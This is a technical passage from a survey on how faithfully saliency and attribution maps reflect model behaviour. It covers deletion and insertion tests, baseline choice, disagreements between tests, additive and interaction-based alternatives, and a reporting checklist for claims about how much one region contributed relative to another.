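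Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) also used the measure in *Learn to Rank* to evaluate maps from a network that learns to rank pixels. They trained the network to do well on the areas under the deletion and insertion curves, which depend only on the order of the pixels, and then tested it on the 5,000 images that Walker, Jha and Ewetz had used. The table compares it with Walker, Jha and Ewetz's metric-driven maps and three other methods. TIS removes sets of patches, and Bi-Attn combines the transformer's attention weights with gradients.

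| Method | Insertion area | Penalised insertion | Deletion area | Penalised deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.737 | 0.622 | 0.241 | 0.312 |
| TIS | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.196 | 0.385 |
| Bi-Attn | 0.760 | 0.649 | 0.218 | 0.320 |
| Metric-driven maps | 0.856 | 0.775 | 0.232 | 0.279 |
| Learned ranking | 0.862 | 0.761 | 0.147 | 0.290 |

The network was confident about all these images, so rescaling changes little and the difference between each test's two columns is roughly the alignment penalty. Including this penalty can reverse a ranking. For example, TIS has a better deletion area than Grad-CAM but a worse penalised score.

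In insertion, the metric-driven maps lead Bi-Attn by 0.126 on the penalised score, but 0.096 of that is already present in the ordinary area, so most of their advantage comes from how they order the pixels. The penalties differ more in deletion, where the learned ranking and the metric-driven maps have almost the same penalised score, 0.290 and 0.279, but penalties of about 0.14 and 0.05. The learned ranking's scores fit the output less well, but its much better pixel order offsets this, so the penalty has to be reported separately if the question is about the size of the scores.

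## How far can the tests themselves be trusted?

The tests in the last two sections compare attribution scores with a network's output on altered images, on the assumption that the output changes because content is missing. But covering part of a photograph also adds something, such as a grey square with sharp edges, and the network may not have been trained on any pictures like that.

Suppose the class score is $2a + b$ for two regions that are both at 1, and each covered region lowers the class score by a further 1 because its edges look odd. Covering $a$ then lowers the class score by 3, covering $b$ lowers it by 2, and covering both lowers it by 5. Scores of 3 and 2 fit all these results perfectly. A test would prefer them to the correct scores of 2 and 1, and nothing in the results would reveal the mistake. (For someone who only wants to know what grey squares do to the output, 3 and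 2 are the right answer. They are wrong if the grey square is supposed to stand for absence.)

### How unnatural are the test images?

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) measured the distance from the altered image to the nearest training image at each step of the deletion and insertion tests, using the network's internal representations of both. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from steps where the image was far from anything in the training data. Deletion starts from an intact photograph, and most of its score came from steps where the image was still fairly normal.

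They also gave the network images containing only the baseline. The network should give every class nearly the same logit for an empty image, but for most baselines it confidently predicted particular classes. A black or grey area that looks empty to people can still affect the network's prediction.

Gevaert and colleagues limit this problem in their version of deletion by masking at most 15 per cent of the pixels. Another procedure, remove-and-retrain, masks the highest-scoring pixels in all the training images and trains a new network on the masked images, so that masked pixels become familiar. Gevaert and colleagues object that this tests a different network. The new network can learn to use evidence that the old one ignored, and it may even learn from the shape of the masked area. If the old network recognised zebras by their stripes, the new one might recognise them by their legs, and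 its accuracy would barely fall even though the old network's map was right. Retraining therefore measures how much information the pixels carry in the data, whereas a saliency map is meant to show what an existing network uses.

### Eleven ways to remove a pixel

In their main experiment, Picard and colleagues ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using a ResNet50 network and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated it with 11 baselines, which variously add random noise, use a single value such as zero or the average colour, blur or shuffle the pixels within a neighbourhood, or keep only part of the image's frequency content. The methods' ranking changed greatly from one baseline to another, so a researcher could choose one that makes a favoured method look good.

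The insertion rankings were much more stable. Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because insertion starts from an image made entirely of the baseline. They think it rewards whichever method gets the network back to familiar-looking images in the fewest steps, whatever the baseline is. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a fix, but this did not make the rankings stable.

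They also show that the problem exists in linear models. If removal sets a pixel to zero, methods that rank pixels by weight times value, such as gradient times input and occlusion, get the best deletion score. If removal adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the pixel, the best order depends only on the weights. They conclude that the gradient and SmoothGrad are then optimal, but the proof has a sign error. Such noise brightens pixels on average, which raises the output wherever the weight is positive, so starting with the largest weights gives the worst deletion score. The conclusion holds if the noise is subtracted.

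The corrected version implies that the right ratio between two attributions depends on how the test changes the inputs. Take $2a + b$ with $a = 1$ and $b = 3$. Setting each input to zero lowers the output by 2 and 3. Subtracting noise with an average of 0.5 from each input lowers it by 1 and 0.5 on average. Gradient times input gives 2 and 3, which is proportional to the first pair of changes but not the second. The gradient gives 2 and 1, which is proportional only to the second. The example involves no interaction between inputs and no strange image, and a better-behaved network would not make the two tests agree.

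Picard and colleagues want a baseline to remove information without producing unnatural images, and found that existing baselines that do better at one do worse at the other. Generative models that fill the gap with plausible content also have this problem. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, such a model replaces the snow with more snow, so the class score stays high and a map that correctly highlights the snow fails the test.

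One proposed remedy is to make a separate baseline for each network by searching for an image that sets all activations in the second-to-last layer to zero, so that only the last layer's constants affect the output. To keep the image fairly natural, the search holds the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset's average and changes only how the patterns line up. The resulting images differ a lot between networks and gave a better trade-off than the existing baselines. This is promising, but it is not yet evidence that the rankings are more accurate. A patch of such an image still breaks up the photograph around it, and the search may not find the best image.

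### When a method and its test share a baseline

In the earlier example of a black ball on a white background, each map matched the effects of painting pixels in its own baseline color, black or white. Which map scores better therefore depends on the color the test uses, and the other map looks absurd on that test.

A test can favour an attribution method that alters the image in the same way the test does. Occlusion is the extreme case, because its scores will always pass a test that covers the same patches in the same grey, one at a time. Martino and Tschiatschek suggested that Blur Integrated Gradients may have had a milder advantage of this kind.

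Using a different baseline in the test does not solve the problem, because the test then measures a different effect and a mismatch no longer counts against the method. A more useful test keeps the baseline but measures something the method has not already measured. Ancona and colleagues compared single-pixel occlusion scores with the effects of removing many pixels, so the falling correlation gave information about interactions between pixels. Even then, a good result does not show whether the shared baseline is a sensible way to represent absence.

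### Do the tests agree with one another?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues were among the first to examine the tests themselves. They borrowed tools from psychology, where a questionnaire is of little use if different raters get unrelated results with it. They treated each image as a rater of the attribution methods.

One study trained a network on CIFAR-10 and compared four attribution methods and an edge detector on the dataset's 10,000 test images. The first test removed pixels from the highest score down, and the second from the lowest score up. The third removed single pixels and correlated the drops in the network's output with the pixels' scores, so it was the only test that used the size of the scores and not just their order. Each test removed pixels by replacing them with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

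When the highest-scoring pixels were replaced first, the choice of replacement colour changed which method ranked first. Starting with the lowest-scoring pixels roughly reversed the ranking, and the edge detector, which ignores the network, was among the best. Tomsett and colleagues explain that edge-like maps give low scores to large areas of even colour, where replacing pixels with an average colour removes little. Painting all the pixels along an edge in one colour also leaves the edge visible.

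The study measured how consistent the ranking was from image to image using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. For the correlation test, the values ranged from 0.04 to 0.18.

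An accurate test can still have a low alpha. If one method is better for frogs and another for ships, the test should rank them differently on different images. Disagreement between tests is harder to explain this way, because the tests score the same maps. Even when two tests differed only in the replacement colour, their rank correlation was between 0.57 and 0.77, depending on the attribution method. Between the single-pixel test and highest-first removal, it was between 0 and 0.34, though these two tests measure different things, so not all of that disagreement is error.

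Saturation may also have affected the results. When the pixels with the lowest scores were removed first, methods with negative scores did worse than random overall, but better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was at most 80 per cent. The network was more than 99 per cent confident on 59 per cent of the images, and a probability that close to 1 has almost no room to rise when pixels that count against the class are removed.

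Tomsett and colleagues stress that they studied a single network and that the problems they found may not always occur. Gevaert and colleagues extended the analysis to 14 methods and eight datasets. They confirmed that the tests seem to measure different things and found that results on one dataset may not hold on another, so they recommend running a new comparison for each application. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes changing how networks are trained so that the rankings become more consistent. This could help people who build benchmarks, but not someone with a map of an existing network. More consistent rankings also wouldn't show that the tests are accurate, since a test that only counted bright pixels would be very consistent.

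### Tests that reward high scores

A test can also favour a method because its scores are high or low overall. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this in a test for language models. To measure sufficiency, the test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, blanks out the rest, and checks how closely the model's next-word predictions match its original ones. To measure comprehensiveness, it removes words with those probabilities instead.

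A method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text and therefore does better. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a sufficiency of 0.132, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and had a sufficiency of 0.089. Random scores beat every method in the comparison except Huang and Chan's own, which kept 62 words.

They correct this by raising all of a method's scores to some power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected fraction of words. They repeat the test for fractions from 5 to 95 per cent and calculate the area under the curve. With this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency for both language models in the study. They averaged 0.43 for the first model, against 0.46 to 0.51 for the attribution methods, and 0.37 for the second, against 0.42 to 0.47. The comprehensiveness results were less clear, because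 random scores beat three of the eight methods for one model and two for the other, and the methods only had an advantage over random scores when the fraction was above about half.

The correction makes the comparison fairer, but it removes information about the ratios between scores. Squaring scores of 0.2 and 0.4, for example, gives 0.04 and 0.16, which changes their ratio from 2 to 4. If one map's scores are the squares of another's, the correction makes the two maps identical, so the test cannot be used to determine which has the right ratios.

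The results also contain a sign of damage. Comprehensiveness is measured relative to the effect of blanking out the whole text, so one would expect it to stay below 1. On one set of yes-or-no questions, all eight methods and the random scores had areas above 1.5 for one of the models. Questions where blanking out the whole text barely changes the prediction can inflate this average, but for some inputs, removing part of the text must have changed the prediction more than removing all of it.

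### Models whose contributions are known

Researchers can avoid measuring effects by building a model whose contributions they already know. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used models that add up separate terms, so each term's value is its true contribution. They generated 2,000 of these models as formulas and also trained additive models and neural networks on real data.

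Their measure suits the question of ratios unusually well. They calculate the cosine distance between the list of scores and the list of true contributions, which is 0 exactly when one list is a positive multiple of the other. The table shows the average distances for the neural networks. LIME and MAPLE fit linear models around the input, PDP averages the model's output while one feature is held fixed, and SHAPR is a version of SHAP that accounts for dependence between features.

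| Data | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| COMPAS criminal records | 0.001 | not tested | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.328 |
| FICO home-equity loans | 0.001 | not tested | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.761 |
| MNIST digits | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.660 |

Scores can be a small distance from the true contributions and still have very inaccurate ratios. If the true contributions are 2 and 1, scores of 12 and 11 are at a distance of only 0.04, and equal scores are at 0.05. Even at a distance of 0.001, a true ratio of 2 could appear as anything from about 1.8 to 2.2. With many features, the distance depends mostly on the largest contributions, so the ratios between small ones could be much further off. SHAP's result for the digits is therefore less impressive than it looks, but its results for the tables of data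 are good.

The design also makes the task easier. When a term contains several features, Carmichael and Scheirer compare only the sum of their scores with the term's value. If $x_1x_2 = 1$, scores of 1/2 and 1/2 pass, and so do 1 and 0. The test therefore gives no evidence about how to split an interaction between features. An exact calculation of SHAP would have no error under this rule, so its errors in the table must come from approximation.

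The other concession is an adjustment to the zero point. SHAP measures each contribution relative to its average over the data, and the researchers add the true averages back before comparing. Suppose two features contribute 5 and 3 on one input, and 4 and 1 on average. SHAP gives 1 and 2, the adjustment turns these into 5 and 3, and the result counts as perfect. A user who sees the original SHAP scores would conclude that the second feature contributed twice as much as the first. That is correct relative to the average, but the test checked the ratio of 5 to 3.

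Errors grew for all the methods as the formulas gained features and interactions. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that a method that does badly on additive models should not be expected to do well on ordinary networks, which contain more interactions. Good results on additive models don't show that a method will do well on ordinary networks, because additive models are the ones for which proportional scores are possible.

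### Regions that cannot matter

For images, it is easier to know which pixels contributed nothing than how much each pixel contributed. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele arrange four photographs in a two-by-two grid and measure the share of the positive attribution for a class that falls on the photograph showing that class. A perfect map scores 100 per cent, and one that spreads attribution evenly scores 25 per cent.

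In an earlier version of this test, the network processed the whole grid, so a dog in one corner could support the class of a similar dog in another. A map that highlighted both dogs might have been accurate. Rao and colleagues therefore pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and give each its own final classifier. Each classifier is connected to only one photograph, so the other three cannot affect its output. Covering the other three would not guarantee this, because the shape and position of a covered area can still influence a network.

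Some methods nevertheless highlighted photographs that could not have mattered. In one example, the class under study was a butterfly in the top left corner, but Grad-CAM also marked a second butterfly in the bottom right. Grad-CAM uses the same weight for a learned pattern everywhere in the grid, so if a pattern matters in one corner, Grad-CAM highlights it wherever else it appears. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), an extended study with deeper networks, found that some apparent differences between methods essentially vanish when all of them are applied to the same layer, and that LRP can outperform the rest if its rules are chosen carefully.

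This test checks whether the attribution is in the right place and whether the scores have a correct zero, which ratios require. If all the attribution is on the right photograph and the software then adds a quarter of that total to each of the four, the right photograph's share falls from 100 to 62.5 per cent. But a map gets full marks however it distributes the attribution within the right photograph, even if it puts everything on one small detail. A bad result therefore rules out reading the scores as proportional contributions, but the test doesn't check the ratios between the pixels that did contribute.

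### What does a test take the scores to claim?

Some disagreement between tests would remain even if every measurement were perfect, because the tests check different claims about the map. Shanklin and colleagues sort eight common tests into three groups by the claim each one checks.

| Group | What has to be true of a good explanation | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The scores predict or track changes in the output | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
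| Dependence | Disturbing the highlighted features changes the output | Comprehensiveness, deletion-type curves, prediction gap on important features |
| Retained support and invariance | The highlighted features are enough, or the others make little difference | Sufficiency, insertion, prediction gap on unimportant features |

Only the tests in the correspondence group use the scores as amounts, but adding a constant to every score would not change the correlation they compute. The tests in the other groups use the scores to select or order features.

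Shanklin and colleagues use an example with four features to prove that the groups can conflict. The class score is 20 when all four are present, and removing them one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three sets of scores for the features. The infidelity calculation uses single removals, and the other two tests use the two features with the highest scores.

| Scores | Infidelity (lower is better) | Drop when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Drop when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
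|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each set of scores does best on one test. The scores in the first row equal the effects of removing single features, so they are exactly proportional to those effects, yet they come last on the other two tests because the features interact. Based on these scores, removing the third and fourth features together should lower the output by 3, but it lowers it by 19. In an additive model, no map could beat the exact one on any of the three tests, although the tests could still rank two inaccurate maps differently.

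### Reasons for refusing credit

When a lender in the United States rejects an application, the law requires it to state the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for choosing those reasons. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses baseline Shapley values to divide the difference in the log-odds of default among factors such as credit history, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

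The choice of baseline depends partly on the purpose of the notice, which has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it and should show applicants where they fell short. One method in the official guidance compares applicants with those at or just above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the baseline should be close to the approval threshold. The procedure allows this, but the bank's researchers used a more favourable profile in their illustration, at the 75th percentile of each variable.

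The explanation's purpose is less helpful when features interact. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the logit by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, regardless of the other features. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting the record of credit use alone would lower the logit by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If that record is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

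The notice contains no numbers, but choosing its reasons depends on reading the scores as amounts. Late payments score one and a half times as high as credit use, but removing them has only three quarters of the effect of removing credit use. Ranking factors by removal effect would fix this example. However, if two factors are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, removing just one changes nothing, so both would get zero. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't offer a replacement rule.

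### Would better measurement settle the disagreement?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests disagree mostly because they check different claims, and that researchers have to justify their choice of claim by the explanation's purpose. The opposing view is that the tests all measure the same property imperfectly, and that their results would converge if researchers removed the errors.

The second view clearly has some merit. The replacement colour in the CIFAR-10 study, the number of words kept in the language-model test and the odd edges of covered patches all affected or could affect results for reasons unrelated to what a reader wants to know. Huang and Chan's correction, which involved no discussion of purpose, moved random scores from near the top of the sufficiency ranking to the bottom.

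But the example with four features has no measurement error. Its outputs are exact and its baseline stays the same, yet the three tests prefer three different maps. More careful measurement can't change that, so Shanklin and colleagues are right about the central point. Both views apply to the choice of baseline, as they partly acknowledge. Whether to compare a pixel with black or with white depends on what the reader wants to know, but whether a black patch removes the content is a question about measurement.

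Tests that only select or rank features can't show that twice the score means twice the contribution, so the purpose of checking that claim rules them out. That purpose doesn't determine how to divide an effect that needs two features at once, and the credit case suggests that even a detailed legal purpose may not. Once someone has decided which effect the scores should match, the quality of the measurement matters a great deal, because a patch that itself disrupts the model can make the right ratio look wrong.

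## What can be used when proportions are needed?

Someone who has to say how much a region contributed can often find this out without a saliency map. For two or three regions, a few extra runs of the network with regions removed are enough. For many regions, a fitted formula can predict the effects of removing them, and further runs show how large its errors are.

### Measure the effect directly

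The question must be narrow enough to answer with a measurement, such as "How far does the dog logit fall when we replace the head with a blurred copy?" This question specifies the output, its scale, the region and the baseline. Comparing two regions takes four runs.

| Image | Dog logit | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.0 | – |
| Head blurred | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Tail blurred | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Both blurred | 0.5 | 4.5 |

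Blurring the head has twice the effect of blurring the tail. The last row shows that the two effects add up, so the head also accounts for two thirds of their combined effect. If the logit had stayed at 2.0 with both blurred, the ratio of 2 would still hold for blurring each region alone, but the two-thirds share would be wrong, because blurring the tail would make no difference once the head was blurred.

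The measurement is worth repeating with a second baseline, such as the dataset's average colour. If the ratio drops from 2 to 1.2, researchers should report both numbers.

Removing text can also change the meaning of what remains. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. If the sentence about Charlie is removed, "he" refers to John.

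Each region costs one run per baseline, but 50 regions form 1,225 pairs and far more larger groups.

### Fit an additive approximation

When there are too many groups to measure, one can remove random sets of regions and fit a sum to the results. The fit chooses a constant $b$ and a weight $w_i$ for each region so that

$$\hat u(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

comes as close as possible to the measured class score $u(S)$. The weights then serve as attributions. A second batch of random removals, which the fit has not used, shows how well they predict.

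ContextCite does this for language models that answer questions about a supplied text. Each run drops each sentence with a probability of one half and records how probable the model's original answer still is. The sum predicts the logit of that probability, because a sum can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also uses the logit. ContextCite fits the weights with LASSO, which favours weights of exactly zero and so suits answers that depend on only a few sentences.

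In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98sentences, which takes about 32 times as much computation as producing the answer. Two sentences mattered, and removing both had about the same effect as the sum of their separate effects. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used single words instead of sentences, the predictions were less accurate, perhaps because words depend on each other more.

A common measure of fit on new removals is

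$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \big(\hat u(S) - u(S)\big)^2}{\sum_S \big(u(S) - \bar u\big)^2}$$

where $\bar u$ is the average measured score. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means worse than that. For $\max(a, b)$, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, the best fit has a constant of 1/4 and weights of 1/2. These weights equal the Shapley values, but the fit also comes with an $R^2$ of 0.67, a warning that a third of the variation is missing.

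*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) reports that earlier work found negative $R^2$ values for SHAP scores on inputs with many features. This can happen even when the scores are calculated correctly, because SHAP fits a sum by giving the most weight to inputs that are nearly intact or nearly empty, whereas random removal mostly produces inputs that are about half empty.

Another measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), comes from research on training data. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) use it to test scores for how responsible each training example is for a model's output. They draw random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, and train a new model on each. They then add up the scores of the examples in each subset and calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the models' actual outputs. They estimate that this takes 100 to 500 trained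 models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues adapted the score to text by removing sentences instead of training examples, so each subset takes only one run of the model. The same method would work for image regions.

Suppose four regions add 8, 4, 2 and 1 to the class score when they are visible. The table compares three sets of scores for them. The last column gives $R^2$ over all 16 combinations of visible regions, after multiplying the scores by the best-fitting constant.

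| Scores | Ratio of the first two | LDS, always two regions visible | LDS, all combinations | $R^2$ after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 18, 14, 12, 11 | 1.29 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 20, 4, 2, 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |

A perfect LDS therefore doesn't support a claim about ratios. $R^2$ is better evidence, but an $R^2$ of 0.87, which many people would call a good fit, is compatible with an estimated ratio of 5 when the true ratio is 2. If a report depends on the ratio between two particular regions, measuring those two directly is safer, or at least repeating the fit with new random removals to see how much the ratio changes.

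Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the additive fit to fail when many sentences repeat the same information, and they suggest testing it on a few removals that were not used for fitting. With redundant information, that test can miss the failure. In the zebra example, random removal deletes all ten stripes only once in 1,024 runs on average. A fit to all combinations gives each stripe a weight of about 0.002, and 100 test images will probably show no change in the output. The test set should therefore always include the image with everything removed.

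### Use a model that adds up regions

An additive model makes the approximation unnecessary. For tabular data, this can be a generalised additive model, which fits one curve per feature. That design works poorly for pixels because the same pixel can show a dog in one photograph and grass in the next.

The BagNet classifiers, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced in 2019, compute logits for every class from each small patch of the image separately, then average them over all patches. A patch's dog logit divided by the number of patches is therefore exactly what that patch adds to the image's dog logit. BagNets lose some accuracy because they can't use the arrangement of distant parts of the image. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the right ImageNet class was among the network's top five guesses about 88 per cent of the time, compared with about 93 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50.

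Ratios still need a reference point here. If the network added 1 to every class's logit in every patch, no probability would change, but dog logits of 2 and 1 in two patches would become 3 and 2. Subtracting the network's logit for a blank patch removes this ambiguity. The patches also overlap, so painting one area grey changes several terms at once. Within each patch, the network is as nonlinear as any other. The ratios therefore compare the patches' terms, not pixels.

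All of this applies only to the additive model itself. Training a BagNet doesn't explain a decision that a different network has already made.

### Report joint effects separately

For an existing network with strong interactions, one can keep the interactions as separate numbers instead of dividing them among the regions. Every group of regions $S$ gets its own term:

$$m(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |L|}\, u(L)$$

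The term for a pair is the output with both present, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. For $\max(a, b)$ the terms are 1 for $a$, 1 for $b$ and −1 for the pair. Removing a region deletes every term that includes it. Removing $a$ deletes 1 and −1, so the predicted change is zero. Removing both deletes all three terms, so the predicted drop is 1. Both predictions are correct, and no pair of ordinary scores can give both.

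Shapley values split the joint term equally, so the value of $a$ is $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$. Some software lists these Shapley values next to the joint term, as 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The joint term is then twice the size of each single term instead of the same size, and the three numbers no longer sum to the output. Because ratios between single and joint terms depend on the convention used, a report should instead compare the predicted effects of removal, which are the same under either convention.

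Another approach treats regions that interact as one unit. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, test every pair of features for a joint effect and merge overlapping pairs into groups. A group's score is the rise in the output when that group alone is added to the baseline. In the earlier function $ab + \min(c + d, 1) + 0.8e$ with all inputs at 1, the groups are $a$ with $b$, $c$ with $d$, and $e$ alone, and their scores are 1, 1 and 0.8. Removing a group lowers the output by exactly its score, so the groups can be compared as ratios even though the features within them can't.

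The pair test runs twice, once with all other features present and once with all of them absent. For the product $abc$, the joint effect of $a$ and $b$ appears only when $c$ is present, and for $\max(a, b, c)$ only when $c$ is absent. With 50 regions, the two tests take 2,552 runs. They can still miss an interaction that appears only when some but not all of the other regions are present. Merging can also make groups too large. If every region interacts with its neighbour, the whole image becomes a single group whose score is just the total change in output.

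Larger interactions soon become too numerous to list, since a hundred features form about 79 million groups of up to five. *SPEX* (2025) relies on the observation that only a few of these groups usually have much effect on a language model's output. It gives the example of "never fails", where methods that score single words assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails". According to Butler and colleagues, SPEX's search needs about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 features.

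Their own method, ProxySPEX, needs about a tenth as many runs. It fits decision trees to the outputs for randomly masked inputs and reads the interactions off the trees. This works because when a group of features interacts strongly, smaller groups within it, such as pairs within a group of three, usually do too. One of their tests used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and treated image patches and words as features. With 72 features, their schedule comes to about 900 to 3,600 runs. Across four datasets, the method predicted the outputs for new masks roughly 15 to 25 per cent better than additive fits, whose accuracy stopped improving as the number of runs grew.

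Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, found a faster way to calculate interactions from the trees that works with more than 1,000 features. They also add a correction for whatever the trees missed, estimated from the same runs. Over 54 datasets, their method had lower errors than ProxySPEX. They recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is much larger than $n^{k-1}$ for interactions among up to $k$ of $n$ features. In their CLIP experiment, with 60 to 72 features, the corrected version took about ten times as long and was no better.

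These lists of interactions are still approximations, so they need to be checked on new removals, just as an additive fit does. They are also harder to read, because a reader who asks how much the head contributed may get one term for the head and a dozen more for its combinations with other regions.

### Claim only a ranking

If ratios aren't essential, it is easier to defend an order. Several methods from 2026 learn one directly.

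Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, rank the internal parts of language models, and also apply the method to a vision transformer. At each training step, the method picks a random number $k$ and gives each part a mask value between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

Here $s_i$ is the part's score, and the method chooses $c_k$ to make the mask values sum to $k$. The lower a part's mask value, the more the method replaces its activity with activity from a different input. The method then adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original behaviour as well as possible. Because $k$ keeps changing, one set of scores has to work for both small and large selections. The method came first on a public benchmark for finding the parts of a model that matter for a task, scoring 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up, but the benchmark score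 depends only on the order of the parts.

Arora and colleagues prove that their scores are neither complete nor linear. Adding 3 to every score lowers $c_k$ by 3 and leaves every mask the same. Scores of 1 and −1 are therefore equivalent to 4 and 2, so the ratio of 2 between the second pair is meaningless. Under ordinary gradient descent, the scores always sum to zero, so they can't be read as shares. They aren't linear because a part on its own must have a mask value of $k$ whatever its score, so its score stays at zero. With one common optimiser setting, the first update doesn't even depend on the size of a part's effect, only on how often the effect is above average.

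Arora and colleagues correctly point out that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which covers complete and linear methods, doesn't apply to theirs. But that doesn't give their scores a meaningful zero.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a network to rank pixels by optimising the area under the insertion or deletion curve. Their method turns the scores into probabilities of selecting each pixel, which don't change if a constant is added to every score. Schinagl and colleagues compare the scores with evenly spaced target positions during training. If the scores matched those positions, a pixel in the middle of the ranking would get about half the top score, however little it contributed. After training, both methods need only one pass per image, but each new classifier requires a new ranking network.

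Even a ranking relies on an assumption. Møller and colleagues show that the best ranking contains the best group of every size if those groups are nested, meaning that the best group of $n + 1$ features always includes the best group of $n$. They note that this assumption is weaker than additivity, but it can fail. For $3ab + c$, with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, the best single feature is $c$, but the best pair is $a$ and $b$. Adding $a$, $b$ and $c$ in that order gives outputs of 0, 3 and 4, while starting with $c$ gives 1, 1 and 4. The insertion area is therefore larger for the ranking that puts the best single feature last.

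A saliency map that supports only a ranking of pixels should show only that ranking, for example with one flat colour for the top tenth of the pixels and another for the next tenth. To quantify the effect of the top tenth, one can remove those pixels and measure how much the model's output drops.

### Check a single map

Suppose a map gives the head a total score of 0.60 and the tail 0.30, and someone wants to write that the head contributed twice as much. The following check takes about 107 runs.

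1. Write down the output, its scale, the baseline and the exact outline of both regions. Decide in advance what counts as "twice", for example any ratio from 1.8 to 2.2.
2. Add up the signed scores in each region, using the values from before any clipping, rescaling or colouring.
3. Measure the drops for the head, the tail and both together. If the ratio of the first two is outside the chosen range, report the measured drops instead of the scores.
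4. If the drop for both differs from the sum of the separate drops, limit the claim to single removals.
5. Repeat the measurements with a second reasonable baseline.
6. To make a claim about the whole map, remove 100 random groups of different sizes, including all regions at once. Plot each drop against the group's total score and see how far the points are from a straight line through the origin.

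After the third step, the measured drops are enough to answer the question about the head and the tail. The map is still useful for choosing which regions to measure.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item checklist in July 2026. Six of the items apply directly to a claim that one region contributed twice as much as another.

| Item | What to report | Why it matters for the ratio |
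|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model, input and exact output | Logits and probabilities can give different ratios |
| R2 | What counts as a feature, and all display steps | Scores for pixels and for regions aren't interchangeable |
| R3 | Baseline | A different baseline measures a different effect |
| R4 | How the method represents missing features | Fixed colours and plausible fillings can give different effects |
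| R7 | Number of samples or steps, random seeds and error | Sampling error can change a ratio |
| R9 | One measure of faithfulness and one of stability | This is the only item that compares the scores with the model's behaviour |

The other four items on the checklist cover the path or sampling strategy, the axioms, the randomisation check and the method's known weaknesses. Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

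R9 is too lenient for ratios because it accepts the insertion or deletion area, which depends only on the order of the scores. In one worked example, a study applies Integrated Gradients to a ResNet-50 logit with a blurred baseline and 200 steps, and reports an integration error below 1 per cent and an insertion area of 0.74. These details are enough to reproduce the map, but they don't test the ratios. The other example, on a credit-risk model, reports an infidelity of 0.012 but not the infidelity of a simpler set of scores, so a reader can't tell whether 0.012 is good. To support a ratio, a study would also have to report the measured effects of the regions it compares.
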